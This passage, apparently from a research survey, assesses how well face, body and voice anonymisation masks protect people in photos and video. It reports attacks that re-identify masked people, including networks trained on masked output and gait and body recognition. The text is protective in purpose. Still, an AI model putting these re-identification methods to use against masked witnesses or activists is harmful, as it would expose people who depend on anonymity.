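Such a picture can be rough and still count as a match under HYDRO's thresholds. At an FAR of 0.1%, the CosFace recogniser accepts two faces as the same person if the angle between their embeddings is less than about 77 degrees (a cosine above 0.22). Unrelated faces are typically about 90 degrees apart. Even at an FAR of 0.001%, an angle of 66 degrees is enough. The attack that found 2% to 8% of HYDRO's faces had no access to the exact noise either.

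An attacker may be able to identify someone without restoring the original picture. Guo and colleagues trained a recogniser to identify people directly from protected images, and it succeeded on two systems that had withstood their U-Net attacks. A U-Net's failure to restore a face is therefore weak evidence that the image no longer reveals the person's identity.

HYDRO has been tested against only one design of attack, built by the people who designed the mask. Still, the test was much fairer than those most masks are put through, because they trained the attack on pictures that had already been through the noise and the cleaning. In 2023 they had found that adding noise to FIVA's pictures cut recovery from 99.6% to 0.4%, but the attack network in that test had never seen noisy pictures. They predicted a "cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers would learn to ignore the noise.

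A better attack might still recover more faces. With CosFace as the recogniser, the 2023 attack recovered 99.6% of FIVA's faces at a threshold equivalent to a cosine of 0.37, while the 2026 attack recovered 85% at a similar threshold of 0.40. The comparison is rough because the two versions of CosFace may differ, but it suggests that one trained attack can miss many faces that another would recover.

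HYDRO also trains its generator with the kind of penalty that once pushed the embeddings of FIVA's masked faces to the exact opposite of the originals. The paper's tables include no search with the reversed embedding. That test would be quick to run, and a mask described as close to irreversible should pass it.

*FaceAnonyMixer* (2025), another recent mask, raises similar doubts. The paper describes an attack that the mask's designers trained on pairs of original and masked faces, and concludes that identity recovery "remains infeasible". Its table gives protection rates of 94% to 99% at an FAR of 0.1%, but only 74% to 95% at 0.001%. The lower FAR means a stricter threshold, which should produce fewer matches and so more protection, so something in the table is probably mislabelled. A protection rate of 74% would still mean that about a quarter of the faces had matched.

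To see what these percentages mean for one person, suppose an attacker has narrowed his search to 500 people, including the person pictured, and attacks a HYDRO picture at an FAR of 0.001%. He has a 2% chance of matching the right person and about a 0.5% chance of matching a stranger. He will usually find nobody, but any match he gets will be right about 80% of the time.

A video gives an attacker more than one attempt. If each frame offered an independent 2% chance of a correct match, a hundred frames would give an 87% chance of at least one. Frames of the same person are far from independent, so the true chance is somewhere between 2% and 87%, and the published results don't show where. More frames would also produce more false matches. For a witness who speaks on film for ten minutes, the chance of at least one correct match across the video matters more than the success rate for a single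 picture.

*GAN-Invert* (Kashyap and Ali, 2026) makes the opposite claim to HYDRO's. It states a theorem that a network can undo any mask that changes a picture by only a limited amount, with arbitrarily small error. The proof divides the original faces into small groups of near-identical pictures and maps each masked picture back to the group it came from. This works only if masked pictures from different groups are never identical. If a mask gives two sisters the same new face, no network can determine from that face which sister was masked.

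The theorem therefore fails for masks that merge people, which is what a good mask should do. Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained one kind of network against ten masks designed by other teams, and report that it restored the original faces with high accuracy in every case. HYDRO was not among the ten. Before the attack, they adjusted each mask so that software could still read age, sex, race and emotion from the masked face with about 89% accuracy. A stronger setting might have resisted the attack better, but with lower accuracy on those traits.

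### Tampering with the picture before masking

A reconstruction attack starts from the masked picture. An attacker who has access to a photograph before it is masked can instead make the masking less effective. Rosberg and colleagues altered photographs before FIVA masked them, which raised the match rate to about 20%.

FIVA is vulnerable because it relies on a built-in face recogniser. It uses the recogniser to compute an embedding of the original face, then chooses a new identity at a suitable distance from that embedding. The alteration makes the recogniser compute the wrong embedding, so FIVA measures the distance from the wrong point, and the masked face can remain close to the real one. Any mask that relies on a built-in recogniser could have the same weakness, though the study tested only FIVA.

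The match rate falls as the matching threshold becomes stricter. At an FAR of 0.001%, it averaged 7.3% when the attacker had FIVA's own recogniser and at most 1.6% with a different one. Alterations transferred best when the substitute recogniser built embeddings in the same way as FIVA's. Those computed with FaceNet, which measures distance differently, had little effect.

This attack is a rather odd way to identify someone, because a person who can alter the raw footage has usually seen the face already. It makes more sense as sabotage. An employee could make a published film expose a witness without leaking the original recording. The attack could also start in front of the camera, since other researchers have shown that a sticker worn on the face can mislead a recogniser, but the study leaves stickers to future work.

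The first remedy was to retrain FIVA's internal recogniser on altered photographs. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, this cut the match rate from 20% to 12% for an attacker with FIVA's own recogniser, and from 8.9% to 6.8% for one with the most effective substitute. It also raised the average match rate for unaltered photographs from 0.17% to 0.98%, a side effect the paper does not discuss at length. That increase came entirely from one of the six recognisers used in the test.

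The second remedy is simpler and seems to work better. FIVA's internal recogniser receives a slightly blurred copy of the photograph, which removes the fine-grained alterations that do the most damage. The finished picture loses no detail because the generator still works from the sharp original. Combined with retraining, the blur reduced the match rate at an FAR of 0.001% to almost zero for attackers who used a substitute recogniser. But those attackers had prepared their alterations without allowing for the blur. Rosberg and colleagues leave open how well the defence would hold against someone who knew about it. The same gap made earlier tests of masks misleading.

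### When safety depends on a key

Labarbarie and colleagues tested whether only the right key could restore a face hidden by their reversible diffusion mask. With the right key, recognisers matched 39% to 71% of the restored faces to another photograph of the same person at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, compared with more than 90% of unmasked faces. When one of the key's 128 bits was wrong, recovery failed completely.

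Older reversible masks did worse in the same test, in different ways:

| Mask | What restoring the face requires | Restored faces matched at FAR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Labarbarie and colleagues' mask | The key | 39–71% |
| RiDDLE | The key | 0.3–0.8% |
| RiDDLE with stored data | The key and a code saved during masking | 21–34% |
| iFADIT | The key | 0.3–1.0% |
| G²Face | Nothing secret | 25–80% |

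RiDDLE and iFADIT often fail to recover the original face for someone entitled to see it. G²Face has a more dangerous fault, because it hides the original face inside the masked picture, where anyone with the software can extract it. If a police force released witness videos masked with G²Face, anyone with the software could recover the witnesses' faces.

A 128-bit key has more than 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody will find it by guessing. But Labarbarie and colleagues tested only wrong keys, and an attacker could instead train a network to look for traces of the face that the key doesn't hide. The key changes only the signs of the mask's noise values, not their sizes, so it conceals only part of what the noise contains. Tests with wrong keys can't show whether a network could learn anything useful from the rest, so that question remains open.

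*Fantômas* included a mask that rearranges a picture's pixels according to a secret key. The attacker never learned the key, but could work out the rearrangement from pairs of original and masked pictures, all masked in the same way, and restore faces almost perfectly. Using one key for a whole archive carries a similar risk, because a few leaked originals might help expose the others.

Kashyap and Ali tested an attacker who had less information. He had the masking software but neither the victim's key nor any of the victim's original photographs, so he made training pairs by masking public pictures with his own keys. They report that the attack still restored faces masked by RiDDLE, FIT and a diffusion mask called Diff-Privacy, all of which are supposed to require a key for recovery.

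People masked by RiDDLE can sometimes be identified without the key. In the HYDRO experiments, a trained network identified 47% of them at an FAR of 0.1%. In Labarbarie and colleagues' test, someone with the right key and the extra stored data could restore only 21% to 34% of faces well enough to match. The two tests used different pictures, and the first was probably easier, so the results don't prove that an attacker without the key does better than someone who has it. But they do mean that a film-maker can't fully protect a masked witness by destroying the key, because every copy of the film still contains the traces that a trained attack relies on.

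## Can a face still look like someone and hide them?

Perception-preserving masks are meant to prevent software from identifying a person while keeping the face recognisable to friends. Some interfere with how the software processes the real face, while others replace the face with a similar-looking one. Attackers who train on masked pictures have defeated well-known examples of both kinds.

### Small changes to the real face

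In 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a tool that "cloaks" a person's photographs with small pixel changes before she posts them. A company that scrapes the cloaked pictures stores a misleading embedding of her face, so a later, uncloaked picture from a street camera should not match it. *Fawkes* (2020) reported that the tool's best cloaks worked every time against the recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ in a trial on photographs of one of the tool's developers. By 2021 people had downloaded Fawkes half a million times, and the University of Chicago wrote of a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the tool's developers and Microsoft's system.

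Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, replied that there could be no arms race, because once a scraper has copied a picture, the user cannot change its cloak, while the scraper can keep improving the recogniser. They cloaked public photographs with Fawkes and a rival tool, LowKey, and retrained a recogniser to give cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same person similar embeddings. Before retraining, it misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. Afterwards, cloaked users were no harder to identify than anyone else.

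A scraper could also wait for a recogniser that the cloak doesn't fool. Fawkes's April 2021 update always fooled the recogniser it was designed against, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. Early users could not regain their protection by updating, either. When half of a user's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one, even the recogniser that the update was designed against misidentified the user only 6% of the time. A single uncloaked picture among the cloaked ones also removed much of the protection, and most people already have uncloaked pictures online.

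Later tests of Fawkes support this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* that Fawkes hid 17% to 19% of faces from Amazon's service and 2% to 3% from Face++. They used its middle setting, which may partly explain the drop from 100%.

Many people stopped using cloaks because the changes spoiled their photographs. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) therefore hid the changes inside filters that imitate popular Instagram ones. With its best filter, a black-and-white one called Moon, three recognisers matched only 1% to 10% of photographs to their unfiltered copies, compared with 52% to almost 100% for Fawkes at its strongest. But the 630 people in the user study saw a weaker version of the filters, because the strong one altered noses and added ghostly shapes. The weaker Moon, which people liked, fooled the recogniser it was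 trained against, while the other two still matched 87% and almost 100% of the pictures.

Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that such tools offer no guarantee, but argue that people with little power against those watching them can still benefit from cover, delay and deniability. This is a fair defence of using a filter on a protester's photograph if the photograph will matter for a few months and she knows the filter's limits, but it doesn't extend to someone who has to stay hidden for years.

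### A new face that looks like the old one

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built PerceptFace to avoid this problem by changing the identity itself. One network computes the face's embedding and another records everything else, such as pose and hair. A third, much smaller network shifts the embedding until it is no longer close to the original. A generator then draws a face from the shifted embedding and the other information. During training, a penalty discourages visible changes, especially to the eyes and mouth, where people notice them most. Amazon and Face++ failed to match at least 99% of the resulting faces to their originals.

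The designers argue that friends rarely study a face closely, and instead recognise someone in a photograph from her hair, clothes and build, the occasion, and a rough impression of her features. To test this, they showed 30 volunteers sets of nine photographs and asked them to find every picture of a particular celebrity. Three of the nine showed the celebrity, one of them masked. The volunteers picked the masked picture in 513 of 564 valid answers, or 91%.

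That test doesn't show how much the volunteers relied on the face. Many of the pictures included the upper body, and the two unmasked pictures of the same celebrity gave volunteers something to compare. The designers also left professional attackers out of their threat model and tested the mask only against ready-made face recognisers.

### How FaceLinkGen links masked faces

The FaceLinkGen study by Guo and colleagues tested PerceptFace and three masks that instead disrupt the recogniser: TIP-IM, Protego and WDP (Weakening Diffusion Purification), which makes its changes with a diffusion model. It added the attacker missing from earlier tests, a web scraper who can run each mask on public photographs but doesn't know how it works internally.

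He starts with two identical copies of an ArcFace recogniser, a "teacher" that never changes and a "student" that learns. He takes two photographs of the same person, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and masks both. The student, *s*, then learns to give each masked picture an embedding close to the ones that the teacher, *t*, gives to both clear photographs. In symbols, training reduces

1 − ¼ × Σ cos(*s*(masked *x*ᵢ), *t*(*x*ⱼ))

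where the sum covers all four pairings of a masked picture with a clear one. If the student had to match only the clear version of the same picture, it might learn to copy the lighting or expression. Pairing different photographs pushes it towards what stays the same about the person. A second penalty, with a quarter of the weight, keeps the student accurate on ordinary faces.

The training set had only 2,048 images of 1,024 people. The test used 192 other people and a gallery of 107,676 pictures, nearly all of them unmasked pictures of strangers. In the main test, either the search picture or its counterpart in the gallery was masked, but not both. The table shows how often the right person was the top match.

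| Mask | Ordinary recogniser | Restoring the face with a U-Net | FaceLinkGen's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 54.2% | 88.0% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 25.5% | 82.3% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 3.1% | 48.4% |

PerceptFace did only slightly better than TIP-IM and Protego, although it replaces the embedding and they only disturb it. Even with WDP, which did best, the right person was among the first five results 70% of the time, and an investigator can easily check five faces.

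Masked pictures of the same person can also be linked to each other. When both pictures were masked, an ordinary recogniser with no extra training linked 92% of PerceptFace users and 68% of WDP users. PerceptFace seems to change a given face in much the same way each time, in effect giving its owner a stable false identity. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *Protego* to prevent such linking. For each user, it trains one pattern, wrapped around her face in three dimensions, to make the embeddings of her masked pictures as different from one another as possible. The ordinary recogniser linked only 2.6% of them, but FaceLinkGen's student linked 91%.

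The attack was easier than a real search in one respect, because the right person was always in the gallery. The attacker accepted the first result whatever its score, so the figures don't measure how often he would pick a stranger if his target were missing. The study also left out masks that replace the whole face with a different-looking one, and these vary widely in how well they resist recovery.

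A company might try to stop such attacks by limiting how many pictures each customer can mask. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the training with between 32 and 1,024 people and two pictures of each. The student usually did much better than the U-Net, except against TIP-IM. However, these results average searches with one masked picture and searches with two, which can make the attack look stronger than it is. On WDP, for example, the student reached 40%, but an ordinary recogniser averages 34% without any training. The main result is better evidence against rate limits, because ten accounts each masking 20 pictures a day would produce the full training set in 11 days.

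### Does the attack prove that such masks can't work?

Guo and colleagues explain their results by arguing that if people can recognise a masked face, the picture must still contain information about whose face it is, and a model can learn to extract it. The first claim is hard to dispute when friends recognise the person from the face alone. But they may be recognising a coat, a dog or the person who posted the picture. The face could then reveal very little, although the rest of the photograph might still identify the person in it.

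Friends also have an easier task than a scraper. Picking one person out of 150 acquaintances takes about 7 bits of information (log₂ 150), while picking one out of 107,676 takes about 17. If a mask left 10 bits of identity in the face, that could be enough for friends to recognize the person, while a scraper would still have about a hundred candidates. Nobody has yet shown that a mask can do this against a trained attacker, and a hundred candidates is not many if the attacker also knows the person's town and age.

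The attack worked on four masks, and there is good reason to expect it to work on others. Guo and colleagues think it is probably impossible to keep a face recognisable to people while hiding it from software, but they concede that their evidence doesn't show this. Until a mask withstands an attacker who has trained on its output, its users should assume that if their friends can recognise a masked face, software can learn to do so too.

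### How much does partial resemblance help?

Avatars raise a milder version of the same problem, because their owners may be content with some likeness. *Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality* (Wilson, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting in virtual reality. If the avatars copy their owners' faces, anyone present can take a screenshot and use it to look up the members.

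One of their remedies, AvatarRotation, rotates the owner's embedding by a chosen angle in a random direction, and a generator produces the new face from the result. The team tested it with two face-swapping systems, SimSwap and GHOST, and with a 3D avatar system. The table shows how often an ordinary face recogniser still ranked the owner first, among 1,000 people for the face swappers and 256 for the 3D avatars.

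| Angle | SimSwap | GHOST | 3D avatars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 84.5% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| 60° | 72.0% | 93.8% | 16.0% |
| 90° | 13.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% |
| 150° | 1.3% | 0.04% | 0.8% |

With the face swappers, the first 60° of rotation added little protection. Unrelated people's embeddings are usually about 90° apart, so an embedding rotated by 60° is still closer to its owner's than to almost anyone else's. Most of the protection comes between 60° and 90°, and at 90° the new identity is no closer to the owner's than a random one. The trade-off was more gradual with the 3D avatars. At 60°, gender-classification software still gave the same result for the avatar and its owner 70% of the time, down from 89% without rotation. But the 3D system rotates a compressed list of 16 numbers, so 60° there is not the same amount of change as 60° in the face swappers.

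The 150° setting may be the least safe against an attacker who knows about it, although it looks safest in the table. If the attacker reverses the embedding, as in the FIVA experiments, the result is only 30° from the original, which is easily close enough to match. Wilson and colleagues warn that a full 180° turn is reversible, but they tested only ordinary recognisers, which don't try this. They also measured likeness with software that estimates traits such as age and race, rather than asking people whether the avatars looked like their owners. Partial resemblance can therefore reduce the risk from a casual search, but there is no good evidence yet of how much it helps against a trained attacker.

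### Choosing an avatar close to one's own face

Someone who wants her friends to recognize her avatar's face should expect that a determined stranger could link it to her photographs. That risk may be reasonable in a game, but not in a support group, especially if pictures of her are already online under her name. Her avatar also may not need to look as much like her as she thinks. Earlier research that Wilson and colleagues cite found that people want avatars to match their gender, race, apparent age and style. An avatar can do this without copying her face, though it should not copy someone else's either.

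Someone could also show different faces to different people. Wilson and colleagues suggest using a faithful avatar in private rooms with trusted friends and an altered one in public spaces. Guo and colleagues propose something similar for photographs, in which the public sees a stranger's face and trusted viewers have a key that restores the real one. With either approach, no single picture has to be both recognisable and anonymous, but a friend can still leak a screenshot, and the key-based masking can have weaknesses.

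An altered avatar that never changes becomes a pseudonym, and anyone who connects it to her once can follow it from then on. A new face at every login would prevent that, but the people she meets regularly would have to keep relearning who she was. The changing faces could also expose her if she kept the same username. Suppose each new avatar's embedding is 75° from her own, in a random direction. If an attacker averages ten of them, the random parts largely cancel, and the result is about 50° from her real embedding, close enough for many recognisers to match. She would be safer keeping one altered avatar for the support group and using it nowhere else.

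## Can gait, body or voice identify someone whose face has been replaced?

A mask that covers only the face leaves a person's build, clothes and walk visible, and software can match all three. The risk depends mostly on what the searcher can compare the video with. A match is easy with footage of the same person from the same afternoon and much harder with footage from another month. The voice can also identify someone, and a film-maker has to replace it separately.

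### How software recognises a walk

Most gait recognisers first reduce the walker in each frame to a white silhouette on a black background. *DPAGait* (2026) describes a typical system, which shrinks each silhouette to 64 × 64 pixels and uses a neural network to detect patterns within each frame and across neighbouring ones. The network then combines the frames into a single summary and measures it in horizontal bands, roughly from head to feet. This produces an embedding of the walk, which software compares in the same way as a face embedding.

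Other recognisers track the joints instead of the silhouette. A bulky coat affects a skeleton of joints less, but the skeleton doesn't record the outline of the body. On video from 39 supermarket cameras, the best system using only joints ranked the right person first 38% of the time, compared with 74% for a good silhouette system. Gait recognition therefore relies partly on a person's build.

Person re-identification, which matches a person across cameras, is related to gait recognition but relies mainly on clothing. In most cases it is only linkage, because it connects two pictures without giving a name. *Following the Clues* (Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues, 2025) lists the features it uses as biometrics, pose, clothing, appearance and body shape. It can work from one still picture, whereas gait recognition normally needs a sequence. Market-1501, a standard test collection, shows 1,501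 people filmed by six cameras outside a supermarket in daylight, and many are easy to tell apart by their clothes. A recogniser that relies on clothes loses its main clue when the person changes them, whereas gait and build can stay the same for years.

### How well does it work outdoors?

Gait recognition systems that are highly accurate in the laboratory have been much less accurate on other footage. *MHRGait* (2026) reports a system that ranks the right person first 97.2% of the time when people walk normally in CASIA-B, a laboratory collection of 124 people filmed from 11 angles. The same system reached 67.8% on outdoor recordings from a collection of about a thousand people. An older system, GaitTR, scored 94.7% on CASIA-B and 6.6% on video from a supermarket.

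The table gives some of the best recent results, most of them from the comparisons in *DPAGait*. Different systems produced these results, so the rows show what is possible in each setting, not how one system performs in all of them.

| Collection | People in the collection | Setting | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 124 | Laboratory | 97% |
| GREW | 26,345 | 882 cameras in public places | 86% |
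| Gait3D | 1,000 in the test | 39 supermarket cameras | 86% |
| SUSTech1K | 1,050 | Outdoors, normal walking | 90% |
| SUSTech1K | 1,050 | Outdoors, changed clothes | 64% |
| SUSTech1K | 1,050 | Outdoors, at night | 63% |
| CCPG | 200 | Complete change of clothes | 89% |
| GaitFace | 70 | Up to 100 metres away, weeks apart | 29% |

The camera counts and the size of the Gait3D test come from *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026).

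Changed clothes lowered the SUSTech1K system's accuracy by about 26 percentage points, to 64%. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports almost the same accuracy, 64.8%, for another recent system. The first system reached 89% on CCPG. The most likely reason is that CCPG's training recordings show people in many different outfits, so a recogniser can learn to ignore clothing. Darkness mainly affects systems that use silhouettes. According to *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), these systems reach at most 27.3% in low light, because poor pictures produce poor outlines.

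The last row comes closest to what a stranger with ordinary tools could do. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers outdoors in two sessions several weeks apart, then tested four ready-made gait recognisers. Each search compared footage of a person walking in one direction with footage of the volunteers walking only in other directions. The best average accuracy was 29%, which fell to 24% when the volunteers wore a different jacket. A random guess among 70 people would be right 1.4% of the time, so even these poor results would shorten a list of suspects.

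The effect of camera position was less clear. One recogniser did worse when the second session used a different ground-level position instead of the same third-floor window, but another did better. The two set-ups also differ in height, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing position from the effect of height.

Distance does not necessarily protect people from a searcher with better equipment. BRIAR, a programme run by a US intelligence research agency, aims to identify people from more than 300 metres away and from drones, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes FarSight, a system built for that programme. Its developers trained it on recordings of 3,194 people, some taken from a kilometre away, and tested it on 424 others mixed with about 675 people included only as distractors.

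Some of the test clips showed no usable face, so they are a reasonable substitute for masked video. On these clips, the right person was among FarSight's first 20 gait matches 91% of the time. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, gait alone matched 61% of genuine pairs and body shape alone matched 48%. The previous version of FarSight matched about 18% with each. Part of the gain may come from the gait component's use of full-colour video, though its designers tried to suppress clothing texture.

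The results were much weaker when the person might not be in the gallery at all. If the operators set the threshold so that only 1% of searches for absent people raised a false alarm, gait missed 78% of the people who were present. What an alarm is worth then depends on how likely the person was to be there. Suppose that likelihood is *p*, and ignore alarms that point to the wrong person when the right one is present. The share of alarms that are right is

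0.22*p* / (0.22*p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*))

This gives 96% when *p* is 0.5, but only 18% when *p* is 0.01. A gait search therefore works well for checking a suspicion but poorly for finding an unknown person in a city's records.

FarSight normally combines face, gait and body shape, giving more weight to the face when the picture is clear. A generated face would probably mislead it, because the picture is clear but the identity is false. A searcher who knew about the mask could turn off the face score. On the clips without usable faces, gait alone did almost as well as all three together.

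### What happens when only the face changes?

In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) tested several masks against software that tries to identify people from different clues. They used 50 clips from a large collection of videos of people. For each clip, the attacker had pictures from the first 40% of the original and searched for a match in the last 40% of each masked clip. A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

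| Version of the video | Body and clothes | Body, trained to ignore clothes | Face | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 96% | 98% | 83% |
| Generated face only | 98% | 95% | 22% | 77% |
| Whole person blurred | 79% | 85% | 68% | 62% |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 33% | 30% | 5% | 75% |
| ReGenHuman | 64% | 81% | 26% | 70% |
| MOSAIC | 25% | 20% | 5% | 43% |
| Whole person painted grey | 6% | 9% | 4% | 21% |

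Replacing the face did nothing to stop the body recognisers. The small rise from 95% to 98% means little with so few clips.

This was a very easy search, though, because the attacker compared two parts of one shot, with the same clothes, camera and surroundings. That is closer to the position of someone who holds the raw footage, or of a shop whose camera filmed a pedestrian shortly before a mapping car did, than to that of someone with a holiday video from last year. The shop could use the pedestrian's coat to match its picture of the real face to the masked one.

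The 83% in the gait column probably overstates how well people could be identified by their walk alone. At least one of the clips shows two women in long historical dresses talking in a corridor, and a gait recogniser can match such a clip by its outlines even if nobody's way of walking is recognisable.

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on video from camera glasses worn in a Vienna museum. The recogniser behind the table's "Body and clothes" column found only 29% of people, both in the original footage and with generated faces. The rate was probably low from the start because the wearer's head moves a lot and visitors come and go. Bad footage can hide a person better than a generated face does, but it isn't reliable protection.

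### Can a generator replace the whole person?

DeepPrivacy2 extends DeepPrivacy, a face-masking method, to the whole body. It generates each frame separately, so clothes and features flicker. Newer methods are designed to keep the generated person's appearance consistent throughout a video.

MOSAIC, the mask that Chen and colleagues designed, replaces the whole person in three steps. It first finds everyone in the picture and uses a model that processes images and text to check that they are real people, not paintings or shadows. It then describes each person and picks a different sex, age group, build, skin tone and outfit. Finally, it paints the original person grey and has a video generator fill the gap for the whole clip at once. They also tried giving the generator the original picture instead of the grey one. On the museum footage, this raised the body recogniser's success rate from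 12% to 23%, the same kind of leak that occurs in face masks that start from the original face.

Gait is harder to remove because these masks are supposed to preserve it. MOSAIC's generator never receives the person's skin or clothes, but the grey area has the person's outline and moves as they moved. *ReGenHuman* (2026) describes a video mask as fully private if it covers the whole body and guarantees that no original pixels of the person reach the output. That standard is sensible for faces and tattoos, but it doesn't restrict movement. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the gait recogniser still identified 70% of the people ReGenHuman had masked.

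MOSAIC may hide gait better partly because it copies people's movements less accurately. On a scale where 1 means that the masked person's joints are exactly where the original's were, it scored 0.54, compared with 0.88 for both DeepPrivacy2 and ReGenHuman. This inaccuracy would be fine for a crowd scene, but less so for footage used to train self-driving cars on how pedestrians move.

Painting the whole person grey appears safest in the table because of a misleadingly low gait score. The person-detection software found only 8% of the greyed-out people, and the test counted the rest as failures for the attacker. But a grey cut-out is very nearly the silhouette that a gait recogniser needs, so an attacker who knew about the mask could skip detection and select the grey area directly.

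In *StablePrivacy*, Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) tested gait recognition on MARS, a collection of pedestrian video. Their mask gives the generator the original sequence of poses and a lightly blurred copy of the original, which preserves the type and colour of the clothes. An off-the-shelf gait recogniser ranked the right person first for 24.7% of the original clips, 15.0% of those masked by DeepPrivacy2 and 13.0% of those masked by StablePrivacy. A second version of the recogniser gave similar results. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that clothing colour can identify someone if no one else is wearing it, and that any mask that keeps the pose still leaks identity through gait.

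Both studies used only ready-made recognisers. Neither tested an attacker who trains on masked video, which Bharadwaj and colleagues treat as out of scope and Chen and colleagues leave to future work. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch and colleagues found that a gait recogniser reduced to chance by masking could perform better than chance once trained on masked walks. The figures for MOSAIC and StablePrivacy are therefore better read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

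### Can software disguise the walk itself?

In *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which part of a walk identifies someone, so that a mask could remove it. They removed one feature at a time from laboratory recordings of 57 young adults wearing reflective markers, retrained a recogniser on the altered recordings and measured how far its accuracy fell.

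Few of the changes tested made much difference to identification. Smoothing away the small irregularities in each movement had no effect. Removing the smooth movement and keeping only the irregularities also had no effect in most versions of the test. The legs alone were enough to identify everyone, and the rest of the body without the legs still gave 97% accuracy. A single average pose, with no movement, gave 91%. Using only the changes from one pose to the next, with the body's proportions removed, caused no measurable drop in accuracy.

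Several features of a walk carry the same identifying information, so removing one does little to prevent recognition. Combining two changes worked better. Recognition was 91% from an average pose, but 45% from an average pose made only from the small irregularities. Deleting the leading digits of every marker's position reduced recognition to chance, about 2%, but this drastic change left only a meaningless remainder of the data.

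The researchers also asked 22 people to rate how natural the altered walks looked, from 1 to 5. Smoothed walks and walks with standardised body dimensions got a median of 5, the same as the originals, but these changes did nothing to prevent recognition. The frozen poses got 2. None of the changes that kept only small irregularities looked natural. To hide the walker and still look natural, a mask would have to change many related features together, and the researchers suggest generating a new walk instead of editing the old one.

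These results come from unusually good data recorded in a single session. The markers probably stayed in place between walks, so the recogniser may have learned partly where they were placed on each body. That would help explain why a frozen pose worked so well. Recognition would be less accurate with ordinary video from a different day, as it was for the GaitFace volunteers, who were filmed weeks apart.

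In *GaitProtector*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate a new walk from a sequence of silhouettes. They use a video diffusion model to turn the silhouettes partly into noise, then adjust the noisy version so that the finished walk moves away from the original walker's embedding and towards another person's. Recognition on the CASIA-B dataset fell from 89.6% to 15.0%. To test whether the walks were still useful, they gave masked silhouettes to software that screens for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine. Its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 74.2%, a large loss for a medical test.

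The method is not yet ready to protect a witness. It changes silhouettes, not finished video, and the main test used only 15 walkers. The adaptive attack in the tests turns the slightly grey silhouettes back into pure black and white, which is much weaker than retraining a recogniser. The masked walk also matched the chosen target 56.7% of the time, so if the target is a real person, the mask can create false evidence that they were there.

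### Expressions, head movements and voices

Face swapping copies the real face's pose and expression in every frame because its users want it to. If a woman raises one eyebrow before she answers, her generated face does the same at the same moment. The lips must also match her words, so the video keeps the pace of her speech and the length of her pauses.

People can be identified by how they move. Psychologists call a person's individual way of moving a "dynamic identity signature", and Hanisch and colleagues give Charlie Chaplin's walk as an example. They also cite experiments in which volunteers saw only a few moving dots on a walker's head and joints. The volunteers recognised themselves and their friends more accurately than they recognised strangers. Replacing someone's face does not remove this clue for people who know them, such as a sister or a colleague.

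Among the 57 laboratory walkers, the head markers alone were enough to identify a little under 60% of the walks. Height could explain part of that, but accuracy rose when the researchers kept only the changes in position from one moment to the next, so the head's movement was more useful than its position. This shows that a head can give away identity without any facial features, though the figure can't be applied to a seated interview because these people were walking, not talking.

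Replacing a face does not disguise the voice, which needs separate masking. In *Welcome to Chechnya*, volunteers re-recorded the speech, so the film contains none of the original sound, just as a face generator that never receives the original face cannot copy its features. The new recordings kept only the words and whatever timing the volunteers had to copy to fit the picture. Electronic distortion is riskier because it starts from the real voice. If it lowers the pitch by a fixed amount, for example, someone who works out the amount can largely reverse it. Voice conversion software, which makes one speaker sound like another, also starts from the original speech, so its output needs testing for traces of the original voice.

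Speech researchers have taken such tests more seriously than most face researchers. In work connected to the VoicePrivacy challenge, a competition for voice masks, they developed ways to measure the worst case and how well a mask hides each speaker. They also trained recognisers on masked speech. Hanisch and colleagues set out to apply that practice to faces and gait.

### Who has something to compare it with?

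Gait, body and voice recognition cannot name a person from masked video alone. The searcher also needs other footage or recordings of the same person and a way to link them to a name. This requirement protects most pedestrians from being identified by most strangers.

Good gait records are harder to collect than face records. A traveller can photograph her own face with a phone, but Komaty and colleagues consider it impractical to have people record their own walks for a border system, so they use ordinary surveillance footage as the reference. That footage has no names on it, but it often shows faces. An authority with cameras and a face database could identify someone when her face is visible, store her walk, and later use it to recognise her in a video where her face is masked. Hanisch and colleagues cite reports from China that gait recognition is used for surveillance alongside face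 recognition.

Companies that run virtual worlds may hold better movement records than a camera network, because their headsets and sensors capture users' movements directly and each recording belongs to an account. Hanisch and colleagues warn that a provider could use these recordings to link one person's separate accounts. Other users who receive the movement data could also train a recogniser on it, then look for the same person in ordinary video.

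A witness can withhold some of these cues. Sitting down hides their gait, a close shot leaves out most of their body, and borrowed clothes keep searchers from matching their outfit to that day's street camera footage. *NAZA* shows its soldiers in silhouette, which hides their faces but leaves their outlines visible. The outlines matter much less with the soldiers seated than they would if the soldiers were walking.

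Families and colleagues are the hardest to guard against because they have home videos and voice messages for comparison, and they know how the person moves. The young woman in *Welcome to Chechnya* was hiding from her father, who could have all of these. He would have few candidates to consider, so even a weak match on gait or build could help him identify her.

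## Can the setting, belongings or words give a masked person away?

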